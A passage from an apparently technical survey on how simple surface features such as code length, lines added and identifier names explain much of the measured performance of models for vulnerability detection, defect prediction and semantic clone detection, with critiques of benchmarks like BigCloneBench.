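Length alone could explain the typical probe's score of 0.78 on the 564 pairs of nearly equal length. The paper gives length a score of 0.5 on these pairs, but its own counts contradict that. Only 125 of all the pairs have a longer vulnerable version, so at least 439 of these 564 have a longer fixed one, and the shorter-version rule would rank at least 78% of them correctly. Matching lengths to within 5% doesn't prevent this, because the fixed version can still be the longer one in most pairs, and a ranking counts a difference of one token as much as a difference of a hundred.

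The pairs in which the fix removed code are more informative, because a probe that measured only length would get nearly all of them wrong. The typical probe got 55% right, which is close to chance but means it must use other information too. Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the probes respond to the kind of code that fixes add, which would explain why they fail when a fix only removes code. Functions are often vulnerable because a check is missing, so this signal is not entirely spurious, but detecting it is a much narrower ability than recognising vulnerabilities.

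Giving equal weight to fixes that lengthen a function and fixes that shorten it cancels the rule's advantage, so the rule scores 50%. Based on the published figures, the probes would then score about 70% and TF-IDF about 61%.

### What the low scores say about current AI systems

The best of the 68 models got 27% of the pairs right, but this is not enough to conclude that language models are poor at finding vulnerabilities. Many flaws depend on code outside the function, so giving both versions the same answer may be the best a model can do in those cases. Nobody has measured how well human experts do on these pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk used a single prompt, and the models could not look at the rest of the project or run anything. They also mention a system of several cooperating models that reached 64% on 435 PrimeVul pairs by first working out how the code is supposed to behave.

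*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on whole programs, using 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects. A model receives a project's source code and a short description of a flaw, and must produce an input, such as a file, that triggers the flaw. The researchers then run the program on this input with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program and reports an error when it misuses memory. The input succeeds only if it crashes the version before the fix but not the version after it.

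*CyberGym* is also a paired test, but the program's behaviour decides the result. A model can get a yes-or-no answer right by luck, and more often by using any feature that correlates with the labels. In *CyberGym*, it instead has to find an input that reaches the faulty line with the wrong value. Almost all inputs are harmless, and knowing that a function is long or lacks a check is not enough to find a harmful one. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which automated tools that try random inputs took a median of 324 days to reveal a flaw in the projects the benchmark draws from.

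A model might pass this check by remembering a published input from its training data, which is one reason to look for flaws that nobody has found before. Sanitizers detect only some kinds of flaw, mainly memory errors. A program that a model fails to crash may still be unsafe, so the check doesn't measure how well a model recognises safe code.

The best systems succeeded on about 20% of the *CyberGym* tasks in 2025, but results from 2026 are much stronger. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 112 flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which proved to be real. They credit the sanitizer, which separates real memory errors from imagined ones. Yet Claude Opus 4.8, a later model in the same series, gave the same answer to both versions in 80% of the pairs in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test.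 Low pair scores are therefore weak evidence of what such models can do when they have a whole project and can run it.

According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, early attempts to have GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 judge code by reading it produced too many false alarms to be practical. Later systems wrote and ran test cases and discarded suspected bugs they could not reproduce. With this approach, Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla credits both better models and better tools but does not separate their contributions.

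Some reported flaws have not passed such a check. Anthropic says that reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated as serious in open-source projects, and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as serious. Garrity (2026) is more sceptical in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Developers had fixed 202 of the findings on Anthropic's public list, and 245 had been withdrawn. Of five findings reported to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, one was a confirmed vulnerability. However, another 2,096 findings on the list were waiting for a fix, so we cannot yet calculate an error rate from these numbers.

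*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the paired test. In each of its 100 tasks, a model receives the vulnerable and repaired versions of a compiled program, without source code or a description of the flaw. The best system identified the flaw in 88 tasks and produced a working exploit in 20. The task is easier than a paired test because the model knows from the start that one version contains a flaw, but the model also has to explain or demonstrate what the flaw is, which is harder.

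Models newer than those in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study have improved further. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 security challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The counts of newly found flaws don't measure how many the models missed, since nobody knows how many flaws Firefox or any other large program contains.

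## Lines added as a predictor of defective code changes

Just-in-time defect prediction means estimating, when a developer submits a change to a program, whether it will introduce a bug. Teams can use the estimate to decide which changes need closer review. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction*, found that the number of lines a change adds predicted bugs better, on average, than two neural networks given the text of the change. This resembles the results for function length in vulnerability data, but there is more reason to treat size as real evidence here, because every added line is another opportunity for a mistake.

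### Tracing a bug back to a change

Researchers label old changes by working backwards from later fixes, usually with a procedure called SZZ after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller:

1. Search the commit messages for bug fixes.
2. List the existing lines that each fix modified or deleted.
3. Use the version-control system's "blame" command to find the commit that last changed each of those lines, and label that commit defective.
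4. Label all other commits clean.

Zeng and colleagues give an example from Gerrit, a code-review tool. A developer replaced a call that fetched a complete list with a variable that sometimes held only part of it. The developers took two years to notice the bug and restore the call. The bug was a single changed line, so a rule based on size would have rated it among the safest changes in the project.

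*ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier audit in which only about half of the commits that SZZ labelled defective had introduced a bug. SZZ is also more likely to label a commit defective if it adds many lines, because later fixes have more of its lines to touch. A commit that only deletes code leaves no lines to trace back to it, so SZZ counts it as clean even if it introduced a bug.

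Zeng and colleagues argue that these errors do not directly affect their comparison because every model had the same labels. That argument would hold if the errors were random, but errors that fall mostly on large commits probably help a rule that counts added lines more than they help a model that looks for mistakes.

### One feature against two networks

The first of the two networks, DeepJIT, processes a commit's message and its changed code. The second, CC2Vec, extends DeepJIT with a component that represents the added and deleted code separately and compares them. Hoang, Kang and colleagues (2020) reported in *CC2Vec* that this component raised AUROC from 0.768 to 0.822 on Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and from 0.751 to 0.809 on OpenStack, a cloud-computing system.

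When Zeng and colleagues repeated these experiments, they got averages of 0.771 for DeepJIT and 0.784 for CC2Vec. They also found that DeepJIT's published program replaced the changed code in each file with the same fixed label, up to ten per commit, so the network could learn little from this input except how many files had changed. When they supplied the real code, as the original DeepJIT paper describes, DeepJIT's average fell to 0.744, which means the file count had been more useful than the code.

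*JITLine* (Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn, 2021) reports that CC2Vec's training also used the test commits, though not their labels. Excluding those commits lowered CC2Vec's F1 by 38.5% on OpenStack and 45.7% on Qt.

The original data contained about 37,000 commits from two projects. Zeng and colleagues collected 310,370 commits from six projects, and 26% of them were defective. For the main comparison, they used three recent years of commits from each project, training on the first 80% and testing on the rest. Using only the training data, they tried 14 conventional features one at a time, including the number of files changed and the developer's experience. Lines added did best, with an AUROC of 0.724, compared with 0.721 for all 14 together. They trained a logistic regression on this feature alone and called it LApredict.

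| AUROC | Lines added | DeepJIT | CC2Vec | All 14 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qt | 0.744 | 0.693 | 0.694 | 0.665 |
| OpenStack | 0.749 | 0.713 | 0.723 | 0.725 |
| Eclipse JDT | 0.676 | 0.670 | 0.665 | 0.674 |
| Eclipse Platform | 0.746 | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.640 |
| Gerrit | 0.750 | 0.703 | 0.699 | 0.657 |
| Go | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.692 | 0.675 |
| Average | 0.725 | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.673 |
| Average, trained on other projects | 0.725 | 0.681 | 0.677 | 0.649 |

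The lines-added rule performs best on four of the six projects. CC2Vec's advantage over DeepJIT disappears on the larger dataset. Training the rule took about a hundredth of a second, compared with about 15 minutes for either network.

Zeng and colleagues also point out that the rule's AUROC doesn't drop when the rule is trained on other projects. This is because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and a logistic regression with one positively weighted feature always ranks commits from most lines added to fewest. Training changes only the probabilities the commits receive, so the constant AUROC doesn't mean that the rule has learned something general. A team would still have to choose an alarm threshold for its own project.

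The regression with all 14 features does worst, even though lines added is one of them. It nearly matched lines added alone within the training data, so the other features' relation to bugs probably changed over time.

### Newer models

Later models beat the rule, but not by much. In *KG-Commit*, Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods on 78,206 commits from 11 Apache projects. The models classified the commits in chronological order and could learn only from labels that would have been available when each commit was made. Their own method, KG-Commit, stores a project's history, code structure and vocabulary in a graph.

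| | Input | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| KG-Commit | Project graph | 0.809 |
| JITLine | 12 change metrics and the tokens in the change | 0.792 |
| Random forest | 12 change metrics | 0.774 |
| Gradient boosting | 12 change metrics | 0.768 |
| Lines added | One change metric | 0.750 |
| DeepJIT | Commit message and changed code | 0.720 |
| Logistic regression | 12 change metrics | 0.716 |

KG-Commit scores 0.059 higher than the one-feature rule on average and beats it on ten of the 11 projects. JITLine, a random forest that combines the metrics with token information, scores 0.042 higher than the rule, and its difference from KG-Commit is not statistically significant. Most of the improvement over counting lines therefore comes from other fairly simple features. *CCRep* (2023), which uses a neural network pre-trained on code, reports a similarly modest average improvement of 5.6% over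 the rule.

Large language models have done better in some tests. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, tested several at Meta for blocking code changes that would cause an outage. The existing system was a logistic regression on about a dozen features, including the amount of code changed and the author's experience. If the riskiest 10% of changes were blocked, the regression would have caught 27.9% of those that caused outages, a smaller BERT-type model about 24%, and a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on past changes and outages about 42%. Lines added alone would probably do worse than the regression, so the largest model is likely to outperform that single feature substantially.

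Kurup, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, seem to have found the opposite at Amazon Prime Video. XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, reached an F1 of 0.85 using 28 features of each change. Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted with six examples but not trained for the task, reached only 0.26. But only 5% of the commits were risky, which keeps F1 low. Sonnet's precision and recall imply that it caught 78% of the risky commits and flagged 22% of the safe ones, which is respectable.

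XGBoost's score may be too high because Kurup and colleagues split the commits at random, so the model could train on commits that were made after the test commits or were very similar to them. XGBoost's precision and recall on a sample of Apache commits imply an AUROC of at least 0.86, while KG-Commit averaged 0.81 on commits from the same collection taken in chronological order.

Without any examples, Sonnet caught 80% of the defective Apache commits and flagged about 27% of the clean ones. The geometric mean of its recall and the share of clean commits it passed is 0.76. Hesamolhokama and colleagues report 0.65 for lines added and 0.71 for KG-Commit on the same measure. The samples differ, and Sonnet's training data may have included the later bug fixes, so this is only weak evidence that a language model can beat the lines-added rule without special training. Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025,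 so it is a poor guide to what current models can do.

Kurup and colleagues call measures of volume, such as lines added and deleted, noisy predictors because removing them left F1 unchanged. But a model using only these measures reached an F1 of 0.57, compared with 0.10 from flagging every commit, so they seem to be informative but redundant with the other features. SZZ's bias toward large commits cannot explain this result, because the labels came from incident reports in which engineers had identified the responsible commit. However, the random split of the data may have inflated the score.

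A higher score still does not show that a model understands a change. For ReDef, Nam and colleagues took defective changes from commits that developers later reverted. This gave much cleaner labels, with 92 of the 100 they checked being correct. They fine-tuned four code models and then scrambled the information about the edit, for example by swapping the added and deleted code. Performance hardly changed, and they concluded that the models rely on superficial cues. But the scores had little room to fall. CodeBERT's best F1 was 0.40, and flagging every change as defective would score about 0.38. In two of the four tests, they also scrambled the training data, so the models could learn to ignore the scrambled information.

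### Bugs found per line inspected

AUROC gives a ten-line change and a thousand-line change equal weight, although the second takes far longer to review. Effort-aware evaluation accounts for this difference. A common measure is the number of defective changes reviewers would find if they worked through the changes in the order a model recommends and stopped after 20% of all changed lines.

The table shows eight invented changes, four of them defective, with 1,000 lines in total. The last three columns give the order in which a reviewer would inspect them. The "code model" is a hypothetical classifier that recognises some kinds of mistake.

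| Change | Lines | Defective | Largest first | Code model | Smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | yes | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 250 | yes | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 150 | no | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| D | 80 | yes | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| E | 50 | no | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| F | 40 | yes | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| G | 20 | no | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| H | 10 | no | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| **AUROC** | | | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| **Found in 200 lines** | | | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

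There are 16 pairs of a defective and a clean change. Ranking changes by size, largest first, orders 13 pairs correctly and the code model orders 12, so the size ranking has the higher AUROC. But a reviewer who can read 200 lines and follows the size ranking reads only the first half of change A and completes no review. A reviewer who follows the code model's ranking finds F and D within 120 lines.

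Reviewing the smallest changes first also finds two defective changes within 200 lines, although this ranking's AUROC is far below chance. Effort-aware evaluation therefore has its own trivial baseline, the reverse of the size rule.

This helps explain an older dispute. In 2016, Yang and colleagues reported that unsupervised predictors, which need no labels and sort changes by a single metric, lowest first, beat trained classifiers on effort-aware measures. Fu and Menzies (2017), in *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction*, repeated the study and rejected its specific conclusions, partly because the simple predictors varied widely in quality. But they also found that the trained classifiers were not outstandingly better. Low values of many of these metrics go with small changes, which effort-aware measures reward, and this probably helped the simple predictors.

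Reviewers who checked commits in the order ranked by KG-Commit would find 65.3% of the defective ones in the first 20% of changed lines, compared with 63.3% for JITLine. It is hard to judge how much of these recent scores comes from recognising risky code without the score for ranking the same commits from smallest to largest.

### When size is a spurious feature

Suppose that every line has the same small probability *q* of containing a bug, independently of the others. A change of *n* lines then contains at least one bug with probability

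P = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each added line independently has a probability *q* = 0.001 of containing a bug, the probability that a change contains at least one is 1% for 10 lines, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Size therefore predicts well which changes are defective, including new ones, even though every line is equally likely to contain a bug. A reviewer with time for 1,000 lines should expect to find one bug whichever changes they choose.

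The formula also explains why the effort measure favours small changes. A hundred ten-line changes include about one defective change on average, while a single thousand-line change averages only 0.63, because several bugs in the same change count once. A count of lines also leaves out the time reviewers need to become familiar with each change.

Whether size is a spurious feature therefore depends on the classifier's task. Size is legitimate evidence for estimating how likely a change is to cause trouble, for instance when deciding which releases should wait until after a holiday. It is spurious when the task is to recognise faulty code, because it correlates with the label but is not itself a fault. A high AUROC for lines added supports using size to estimate risk, but it is almost no evidence that a classifier can recognise faulty code.

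If a developer splits a thousand-line change into ten commits of 100 lines, the estimated risk of each commit is 9.5%, compared with 63% for the original change, although the code and its bugs are the same. A classifier that recognised the bugs would still flag the commits that contain them. The lower scores are therefore not evidence that the code has improved. Splitting can still be useful because small changes are easier to review, and Meta's review tool recommends it for large changes.

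This matters more as companies use such scores to make decisions. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), Meta now uses its risk score to decide which changes are eligible for automated review. A score that mostly tracked the size of a change would let through changes like the one-line bug in Gerrit.

A reviewer who gets a warning about a change still has to find the problem. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) write in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction Models* that a risk score alone gives Meta's engineers too little to act on, especially for large changes. Only about two changes in a thousand cause an outage, so even a model that catches 42% of these by blocking a tenth of all changes is wrong about more than 99% of the changes it blocks.

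Liu and colleagues therefore highlight the two sections of a change that the language model weights most heavily. These sections made up 26% of the changed lines on average, and 54% of the time they covered the lines that experts held responsible for the outage. That is better than choosing lines at random, but size may also contribute to this result, because the method scores a section by adding up the scores of its highest-scoring lines, which can favour longer sections. Highlighting the two longest sections would be a useful baseline.

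### Size as a confounder

Researchers had a similar argument about code metrics 20 years earlier. Many studies had found more bugs in classes, the units that make up object-oriented programs, that scored highly on some metric, such as the number of other classes they use. But these classes also tend to be longer, and longer classes contain more bugs anyway. In *The confounding effect of class size on the validity of object-oriented metrics*, El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2001) showed that size strongly distorted these associations, and questioned the earlier results. Tahir and Xiao (2021) note that a 2014 study found the same for most of the metrics, and that both studies recommend controlling for size before judging any one metric.

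In a published comment on that paper, Evanco (2003) objected that a confounder must causally precede the variable it distorts, and that size does not precede these metrics. For example, a class may be long because its designer gave it too many tasks. Controlling for length would then hide some of the harm the design does.

Evanco's objection matters for the question of what causes bugs, but less for the claim that a metric or a neural network detects something besides size. Testing that claim requires comparing changes of similar size. Zeng and colleagues compared overall scores, so their results don't settle whether DeepJIT has learned anything that a line count misses. A network can score lower than the size rule overall and still be better at telling which of two changes of the same length is defective.

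## Identifier names in the detection of code clones

In vulnerability detection and defect prediction, the surface feature that did most was the amount of code. In the detection of code clones it is the names in the code. Clones are pieces of code that are copies of each other or do the same job. Developers look for them because a bug in one copy usually needs fixing in the others too. Copies that differ only in layout, names or a few lines are fairly easy to find by comparing text or syntax trees. Semantic clones are harder, because they do the same job in different ways. These two Java methods both add up the whole numbers from 1 to their argument:

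```java
int total(int n) {
    int sum = 0;
    for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) sum += i;
    return sum;
}

int gauss(int k) {
    return k * (k + 1) / 2;
}
```

Two pieces of code can behave identically without sharing a single identifier (a name a programmer chose for a variable, method or type). No program can decide in every case whether two pieces of code behave identically, so researchers train classifiers on labelled pairs, most often from BigCloneBench, a dataset of Java methods. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Assessing and Improving an Evaluation Dataset for Detecting Semantic Code Clones* that a model given little more than which identifiers occur in each method can score about as well on BigCloneBench as neural networks that use the code's structure.

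### The construction of BigCloneBench

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, describe how the dataset's makers built it from 25,000 open-source projects:

1. Choose common programming tasks, called functionalities, such as "Copy File" or "Connect to FTP Server". The first version has 10 and the current one 43.
2. Write about 100 example methods, at least one for each functionality.
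3. Search the projects for keywords. A method matches "Copy File" if it contains `getChannel`, `transferFrom`, `FileUtils.copyFile`, both `read` and `write`, or one of a few similar terms. This search found 37,102 methods.
4. Ask human judges whether each method performs the functionality. A method may do other, unrelated things as well. For 88% of the methods, only one judge decided.
5. Pair the methods automatically. Any two accepted methods or examples for the same functionality become a true clone pair. Each example also forms a false pair with every method that the judges rejected.

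The judges accepted 3,084 methods for "Copy File". Adding six examples gives 3,090 methods, which form 3,090 × 3,089 / 2 = 4,772,505 true pairs. Nobody checked these as pairs. The whole dataset has 8.9 million true pairs and 288,367 false ones. A program sorted the true pairs by how much text they share, and 95% fell into the hardest category, where the two methods share less than half. According to Yu and colleagues, the program replaced all identifiers with the same placeholder for this comparison. Two methods can therefore count as very different and still share most of their identifier names.

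The keyword search made such pairs common. A method that copies a file, for example, was left out of the dataset if it used none of the search terms, so the methods within a functionality have similar names. These similarities would not help a classifier much on the original false pairs, because the rejected methods matched the same keywords. But neural networks need more false pairs than the dataset contains, so several teams created them by pairing methods from different functionalities. Yu and colleagues used a version with such pairs, containing 9,134 methods from 10 functionalities. The two methods in a pair come from the same keyword search if the pair is true and from different searches if it is false, so a classifier can get most labels right by checking whether the names match.

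### A model that sees which names occur

To measure how far the names differ, Yu and colleagues listed the 20 most frequent identifiers in each functionality and compared the lists with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of names in both lists divided by the number in either:

J(*X*, *Y*) = |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*|

Two lists of 20 that share *k* names have a coefficient of *k*/(40 − *k*). The average over all pairs of functionalities in BigCloneBench is 0.038, or about one or two shared names. For example, `MessageDigest` is typical of methods that compute a hash, and `FTPClient` is typical of methods that log in to a server. In OJClone, a dataset of students' C programs for set problems, the average is 0.469, or about 13 shared names. Students tend to call their loop variables `i` and `j` whatever the problem is.

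Yu and colleagues then built a classifier that they call "undesirable-by-design", because nobody should want a clone detector to work this way:

1. Parse each method into a syntax tree and list the different labels in it. Most are names, but some are kinds of statement, such as `ForStatement`. Discard their order and how often they occur.
2. Turn each label into a list of numbers based on its characters, and multiply this by a learned matrix to get 100 new numbers.
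3. For each of the 100 positions, keep the largest value that any label produced. The result is a vector *v* that represents the method.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of the two methods' vectors, *s* = *u*·*v* / (‖*u*‖‖*v*‖), and call the pair a clone if *s* exceeds a threshold.

Training adjusts the matrix to minimise (*s* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for clones and −1 for other pairs. The model can detect that a method contains a loop and the name `digest`, but not whether `digest` is inside the loop.

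The table compares its F1 with that of three neural networks. ASTNN and TBCCD process the syntax tree, and FA adds connections to the tree to represent the program's flow. FA works only on Java. The last row follows from the share of clones, which is 13.7% in BigCloneBench and 6.7% in OJClone.

| | BigCloneBench | OJClone |
|---|---|---|
| FA | 0.96 | – |
| TBCCD | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ASTNN | 0.93 | 0.98 |
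| Linear model | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Call every pair a clone | 0.24 | 0.13 |

On BigCloneBench, the linear model ties with ASTNN and comes within 0.03 of the best network. On OJClone, it falls far behind the networks, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it fails there, but its score of 0.70 is still far above 0.13. The names and kinds of statement in a program are evidently quite informative about the problem it solves, as operator counts were in *CodeNet*.

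### Renaming the identifiers

Giving a variable another name does not change what a program does, so renaming can show whether the networks rely on names too. Yu and colleagues replaced the names of types, variables and methods in BigCloneBench with neutral ones and called the result AbsBigCloneBench. The average overlap between functionalities rose from 0.038 to 0.484, about the level of OJClone. They trained and tested the four models on each version and also across versions:

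| F1 | Original names throughout | Renamed throughout | Trained on original, tested on renamed | Trained on renamed, tested on original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| TBCCD | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| ASTNN | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Linear model | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The networks trained on the original names score 0.16 to 0.28 lower when neutral names replace the originals, so they depended on the original names. Some of this loss may occur because the networks never saw the neutral names in training, but a detector that compared what the methods do would not need the names.

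The networks recover almost completely when they are trained on renamed code, while the linear model loses 0.10. ASTNN's recovery is less certain, because its published precision and recall imply an F1 of 0.88 rather than 0.93. Such networks can therefore learn from something besides the names programmers choose. They apparently did not have to while those names were available, as one would expect if learners settle on easy features.

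It is less clear what the networks learn instead. Yu and colleagues had good reason to keep calls to library functions in AbsBigCloneBench, because replacing a call such as `FileUtils.copyFile` with another would change what the program does. But many of the keywords for "Copy File" are library calls, so part of the original shortcut survives the renaming. This may be why the linear model still reaches 0.83. In a version without any names or library calls, the networks' F1 fell to between 0.66 and 0.77 and the linear model's to 0.44. The networks can evidently use the structure of the code, but the structure may only tell them which of the 10 functionalities a method belongs to.

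Later detectors are also sensitive to such edits. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors, including two of their own earlier systems, on three datasets with 51 kinds of rewriting that preserve a program's behaviour, such as renaming variables or turning `a < b` into `b > a`. In 25 combinations of a trained detector and a dataset, the F1 was above 90% on the original code, and in 21 of these it fell by at least ten points when they applied all the rewrites together. In some cases the detector still ranked clones above other pairs and only its threshold no longer fitted, so a drop in F1 does not always mean that a detector can no longer tell them apart. Yu and colleagues' figures for models tested across versions could include some losses of this kind.

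### What counts as the same functionality

The labels may also favor classifiers that rely on keywords. Under the dataset's rules, a method that copies a file and a method that logs in to a server, uploads a file and logs out are clones, because both copy a file. The two methods have different main purposes and share little beyond the file copying that the keyword search was meant to find.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul estimated how common such pairs are. They drew 406 pairs at random from the hardest category, with at least one from each functionality, and left out pairs that contain one of the example methods. They counted two methods as functionally similar only if they achieve the same result or perform the same task, and that task is the main purpose of both. Each researcher judged all the pairs independently. They both accepted 23 pairs, both rejected 341 and disagreed on 42, of which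 they accepted four after discussion. Weighting the results by the size of each functionality, they estimated that 93.9% of the pairs in the category are mislabelled (95% confidence interval 91.5% to 96.2%). If all 42 disagreements counted as clones, the estimate would still be 84.4%.

Automatic pairing makes errors in the method labels much more damaging. Both researchers agreed that the named functionality was the main purpose of only 189 of the 779 different methods in the sample (24%), so a randomly chosen pair consists of two such methods only about 6% of the time (0.24 × 0.24). Some methods did not perform the functionality at all. Of two that the original judges had accepted for "Transpose a Matrix", one computes distances between points and the other generates a random graph.

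The estimate depends heavily on how semantic clones are defined. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul required the functionality to be a method's "main or only" purpose. Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025) later objected, in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, that the meaning of this phrase is left open, and noted that some researchers want the definition to depend on what the user needs. For instance, someone who wants to replace every hand-written file copy with a library call would want to find the upload method too. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul accept that a looser definition would give a lower rate, but reply that the dataset's makers define semantic clones as code that implements the same functionality, which is more than sharing one step.

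Their judgements were also much more consistent for rejected pairs than for accepted ones. Of the 65 pairs that at least one of them initially accepted, they agreed on only 23. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which received the general definition without the main-purpose rule, agreed with their final verdict on 394 of the 406 pairs. Rejecting every pair would have matched on 379, so this agreement is weaker support than it seems. *CodeWalk* (2026) describes a check that does not depend on anyone's reading of the code. It ran a sample of the pairs labelled as clones, found that most behaved differently, and left BigCloneBench out of its benchmark. However, identical behaviour is a stricter requirement than the same main purpose.

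As with the wrong labels in vulnerability data, the error rate limits a perfect detector's score. If the 93.9% error rate is about right, that detector's F1 on the hardest pairs could not exceed 0.12. Scores above 0.9 then mean that a model has learned the dataset's labelling rule rather than how to recognise methods with the same purpose. Under the looser definition, a library call such as `FileUtils.copyFile` is legitimate evidence because it copies a file, but a variable name is not.

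Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also reviewed 179 papers that use BigCloneBench and judged that wrong labels could weaken the conclusions of 128 of them. They did not re-run any of the experiments, so they did not show that any of those conclusions are wrong. Researchers continue to use the dataset, and *MAGNET* (2025) calls it well suited to evaluating semantic clone detection because most of its pairs are in the hardest category.

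### Splitting by functionality

Renaming identifiers removes one clue to what a method does. Researchers can also test a detector on functionalities that were absent from its training data, so that it gains nothing from recognising those it has seen before.

Suppose that a training set covers copying files, computing hashes and sorting lists. A network could learn to assign each method to one of these three categories and call two methods clones if their categories match. A random split puts different methods in the training and test sets, but the test methods still copy, hash or sort, so this network would do very well without comparing two methods. It has no suitable category for methods that play a sound. Given two of these, it might assign one to "copy" because it reads a file and the other to "sort" because it contains a loop, and so miss the clone. A detector that compared the methods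 would not have this problem.

In *Can Neural Clone Detection Generalize to Unseen Functionalities?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues tested this on OJClone, where names help less. They divided its 104 problems into seven groups, trained a network on one group, and tested it on new pairs from the same group and from the other six. ASTNN and TBCCD both averaged an F1 of 0.96 on the same group, but on the other six ASTNN fell to 0.42 and TBCCD to 0.48. Calling every pair a clone would score about 0.13, so the networks had learned something that applies to the other groups, but Liu and colleagues conclude that the networks had mostly learned to classify programs.

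Unfamiliar names explain part of the drop. TBCCD represents a name by its characters, so it can make some use of names it has never seen. When Liu and colleagues replaced this representation with an ordinary vocabulary, TBCCD's F1 on new problems fell from 0.48 to 0.31. Training on more problems also raised ASTNN's F1, from 0.44 with about 15 problems to 0.61 with 89, with the amount of training data held constant. Most of that gain came from the first 45 problems.

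Sonnekalb, Gruner and colleagues (2022) found a similar decline on BigCloneBench in *Generalizability of Code Clone Detection on CodeBERT*. CodeBERT had an F1 of 94.4% on the usual test set, 68.3% on pairs of new methods, some with familiar functionalities, and 49.0% on new functionalities. Its precision stayed near 98%, but this is weak evidence that it can tell clones from other pairs, because 97% of labelled pairs in the full dataset, from which they took the new pairs, are clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul calculate that calling every pair a clone would score 98.4%.

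Kitsios and colleagues avoided this imbalance by drawing 100 true and 100 false pairs from each of 23 functionalities. They trained three networks on 22 functionalities, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 23. They also trained on BigCloneBench and tested on SemanticCloneBench, which pairs answers to the same question on the programming site Stack Overflow, and did the same in reverse. CodeGrid treats the layout of the code as an image. The table gives F1 in percent, with accuracy in brackets for the new tests:

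| | Familiar functionalities, as published | One functionality left out | Tested on Stack Overflow answers | Trained on Stack Overflow answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.0 | 85.5 (82.3) | 65.7 (49.8) | 63.2 (50.9) |
| ASTNN | 93.8 | 77.3 (70.8) | 65.2 (48.7) | 42.7 (51.0) |
| CodeGrid | 97.8 | 66.7 (56.0) | 63.8 (51.0) | 49.8 (52.1) |

Kitsios and colleagues report an average drop of 31 points in F1. (They give the largest drop as 48 points, but ASTNN's fall from 93.8 to 42.7 is 51.) Calling every pair a clone would score an F1 of 66.7% on these balanced sets. The accuracies in the last two columns are all close to 50%, so the networks were no better than guessing on the other dataset. The two datasets also differ in style and in what counts as a clone, which could explain some of the drop. In the test with one functionality left out, which uses only BigCloneBench, CodeBERT keeps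 much of its ability to detect clones, while CodeGrid loses nearly all of it.

As a control, the researchers retrained the networks on the same balanced data with a random split. F1 was between 92.5% and 97.8%, so the change of data does not explain the drop. But familiarity with the functionality may not be the only cause. Every false pair in BigCloneBench contains one of the example methods, but only 0.5% of the true pairs do. A rule that labels a pair a clone unless it contains an example would therefore be almost perfect on the full dataset and nearly as good on a balanced sample. With a random split, the same examples appear in training and testing, so a network could memorise them. Leaving out a functionality also removes its examples from the training data. The networks' published precision of 99% or more is consistent with this explanation. Testing the rule on the same pairs would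 show how much of the networks' score it can reproduce.

Part of the problem was the networks' final classifier. Kitsios and colleagues replaced it with one trained to place clones close together and other pairs far apart. This raised CodeBERT's accuracy on the Stack Overflow answers from 49.8% to 84.8%, so its representation of the code contained useful information that the original classifier had not learned to use. ASTNN's accuracy rose to 62.3%, while CodeGrid's stayed at 51.3%.

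They also tried three general-purpose language models, all released by early 2025, which received one example of a clone and one of a non-clone in the prompt instead of training on thousands. When the examples came from a different functionality than the test pair, F1 changed little:

| F1 | Same functionality in the examples | Different functionality |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.70 | 0.68 |
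| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.61 |

A model has little opportunity to learn a shortcut from two examples, so the small drop is unsurprising. The scores are low for another reason, probably the dataset's loose definition of a clone. On OJClone, where two programs are clones only if they solve the same problem, the same three models had F1 scores of 95% to 99%.

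## Length and layout in the detection of machine-written code

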